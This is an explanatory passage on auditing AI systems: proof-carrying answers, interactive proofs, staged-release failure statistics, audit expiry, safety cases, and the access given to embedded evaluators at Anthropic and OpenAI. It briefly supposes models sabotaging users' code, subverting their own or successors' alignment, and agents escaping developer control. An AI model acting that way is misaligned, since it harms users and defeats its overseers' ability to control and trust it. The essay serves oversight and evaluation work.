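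*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) proposed training models to prove that their answers are correct. In one of its examples, a model computes a greatest common divisor. If the model answers 18 for 252 and 198, it can add that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must then divide 18, and 18 divides both, so the answer is right. The checker rejects wrong answers on every input and from every model. Someone still has to measure how often, on average, a model proves its right answers.

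More complicated claims may need an interactive proof, in which the checker asks an untrusted prover random questions. If each round exposes a false claim half the time, the claim has less than a one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) asked whether a prover can reduce the number of labels needed to verify that a model is nearly as accurate as the best model of its type. An auditor can measure the model's own error rate by counting failures, but showing that no other model of that type would do much better is harder and may take as many labels as training one.

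A simple case shows how a prover can help. Suppose each model approves loan applicants whose scores reach a certain cutoff and refuses the rest, and a lender claims that every possible cutoff gets at least 5% of applicants wrong. The lender names two scores. Applicants who deserved approval but scored below the lower one make up 5% of the total, and applicants who deserved refusal but scored above the higher one make up another 5%. A cutoff at or above the lower score refuses everyone in the first group, and a cutoff below it approves everyone in the second, so the auditor only has to check the two percentages to verify the claim.

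Finding the best d cutoffs, one for each type of applicant, takes a number of labels proportional to d, while verifying them takes a number that grows roughly as √d. For 10,000 cutoffs, verification takes about a hundredth as many labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a second family of models, the prover has to query the target function at inputs of its choice, but the auditor needs only random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a family for which verification takes nearly as many labels as learning, so a prover doesn't always help. All these families are far simpler than a language model, and the protocols don't reduce the labels needed to measure a model's own error rate.

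### Learning from use

A developer can also collect the missing evidence after release by first giving the system to a small share of users. If the developer picks those users at random, their cases come from the same distribution as all users' cases, and they supply far more cases than any auditor could invent.

Suppose a system would handle 100 million uses a month at full release. The table shows what a month with no reported failures would rule out, with 95% confidence:

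| Share of users | Uses in the month | Limit if people report every failure | Limit if they report one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 in a million |
| 10% | 10 million | 0.3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 100% | 100 million | 0.03 in a million | 0.3 in a million |

If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, an audit of 3,000 random cases would miss the problem 97% of the time. Releasing the system to 1% of users for a month would produce about ten failures, compared with 1,000 in a month of full release, so a developer who monitors for failures can stop the release early.

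A stage without failures doesn't guarantee that the next stage will be safe. The failure rate could still be high enough to cause three failures on average in a stage of that size, so a stage ten times as large could have 30. If people report only one failure in ten, the larger stage could have 300. Going from 3,000 tests without a failure to 1 million uses is an increase of more than 300 times, and could result in about 1,000 failures. A developer who can't accept that many should begin with far fewer than 1% of users.

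Even one failure is too many if it gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon or lets an agent escape its developer's control. Staged release is the wrong way to test for such failures because it reveals them only after they happen, and limiting a release to 1% of users doesn't make an attack by one of them any smaller. Other harms appear too slowly for staged release to catch. If bad advice about a drug damages patients' kidneys over a year, a month without complaints is weak evidence that the advice is safe.

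Auditing that begins at public release may also begin too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Internal use is in effect the first stage of release, and an outside auditor needs access to the company's records of that use to learn from it.

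### How long an audit lasts

Monitoring also has to continue after full release, because the system and its users change. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests, and say that existing law provides the authority for it.

Wang gives a formula for when an audit expires. If the calibration error can drift by at most λ a month and the audit measured it to within δ, the audit lasts δ/λ months. For medical AI, Wang uses a drift of 0.01 a month and a precision of 0.02, so an audit lasts two months. For financial trading, with a drift of 0.1 a week and a precision of 0.01, it lasts 17 hours. Wang assumed these drift rates rather than measuring them. An audit's possible error has only doubled when it expires, so it still has some value.

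At an error rate of 5%, renewing the medical audit would take about 3,100 labels a month by Wang's formula. An auditor who tracks only the error rate, to within two percentage points, needs about 460 labels every two months.

Developers also replace models, which can change behaviour suddenly. Wang suggests that an audit of the old version could reduce the number of labels needed to verify the new one, and claims a thousandfold reduction if the change in calibration is a tenth of the required precision. Wang's formula gives a thousandfold increase instead, because it counts the labels needed to measure the change ten times more precisely than the auditor needs. An auditor who already knows that the change is that small needs no new labels.

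An auditor can find the most that an error rate could have changed between two versions of a system, without any labels, by running both on the same cases. If they give different answers on 0.5% of cases, their error rates differ by at most half a percentage point. That may not be reassuring if the old rate was 0.1%, since the new one could be 0.6%. But the auditor can then measure the change by labeling only the cases where the answers differ. With 100,000 cases, that means 500 labels instead of 100,000. This works best when answers are short, because two differently worded essays may be equally good.

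### Claiming less

An auditor who can't get better evidence can limit their claim to what the existing evidence supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is far from enough to show that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability.

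Finding no sabotage in 3,000 coding tasks supports a narrow claim: "With 95% confidence, version 2 sabotages fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding tasks like those our customers gave it in June, counting only sabotage that our reviewers would notice." The result doesn't show that the model never sabotages its users' code. If the reviewers notice 80% of sabotage, the limit for all sabotage is 1 in 800. The narrow claim is less useful to a customer who has legal work or uses version 3, but that customer can use it to work out which further tests to ask for.

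Regulators and developers often need a broader conclusion than one test can support. They can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case might include test results, limits on what the system is allowed to do, and plans for monitoring it.

As with repeated red-team campaigns, the evidence counts in full only if it is independent, and even a small shared weakness can greatly reduce its value. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tests are independent, three clean results cut the odds of a flaw a thousandfold. If all three use the same AI judge, and there is a 5% chance that the judge cannot detect this kind of flaw, the odds fall only about twentyfold, and forty more clean tests with that judge would barely lower them further.

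Doubts about the argument's assumptions also add up. If a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 40% for independent claims. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how the errors overlap.

### What access do auditors have?

Most of these options depend on what the company lets an auditor see. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions instead. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and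 that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for how it bears on the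 conclusions. This is harder to accept than it would be for a simple count, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. They will look at training and internal use as well as evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

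OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

More access would not automatically settle more questions, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. As with red-team campaigns, finding nothing is weak evidence if the investigation would probably have missed the risk. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

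The evaluator's incentives also affect how strongly a favourable report indicates safety. Suppose an evaluator gives favourable reports to 90% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report then cuts the odds that a company is unsafe by a factor of 4.5. If the evaluator softens its findings to be invited back, and 45% of unsafe companies get a favourable report, the factor falls to 2. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, can't address this pressure.

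The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings, among other safeguards. It also asks companies to embed several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. This helps if the organizations have different blind spots, but they may all have an incentive to please the company so that they are invited back.

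The letter also calls for openness about the access evaluators receive. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so if its report doesn't mention a problem, readers should be able to tell whether Apollo looked for it and found nothing or couldn't look for it.
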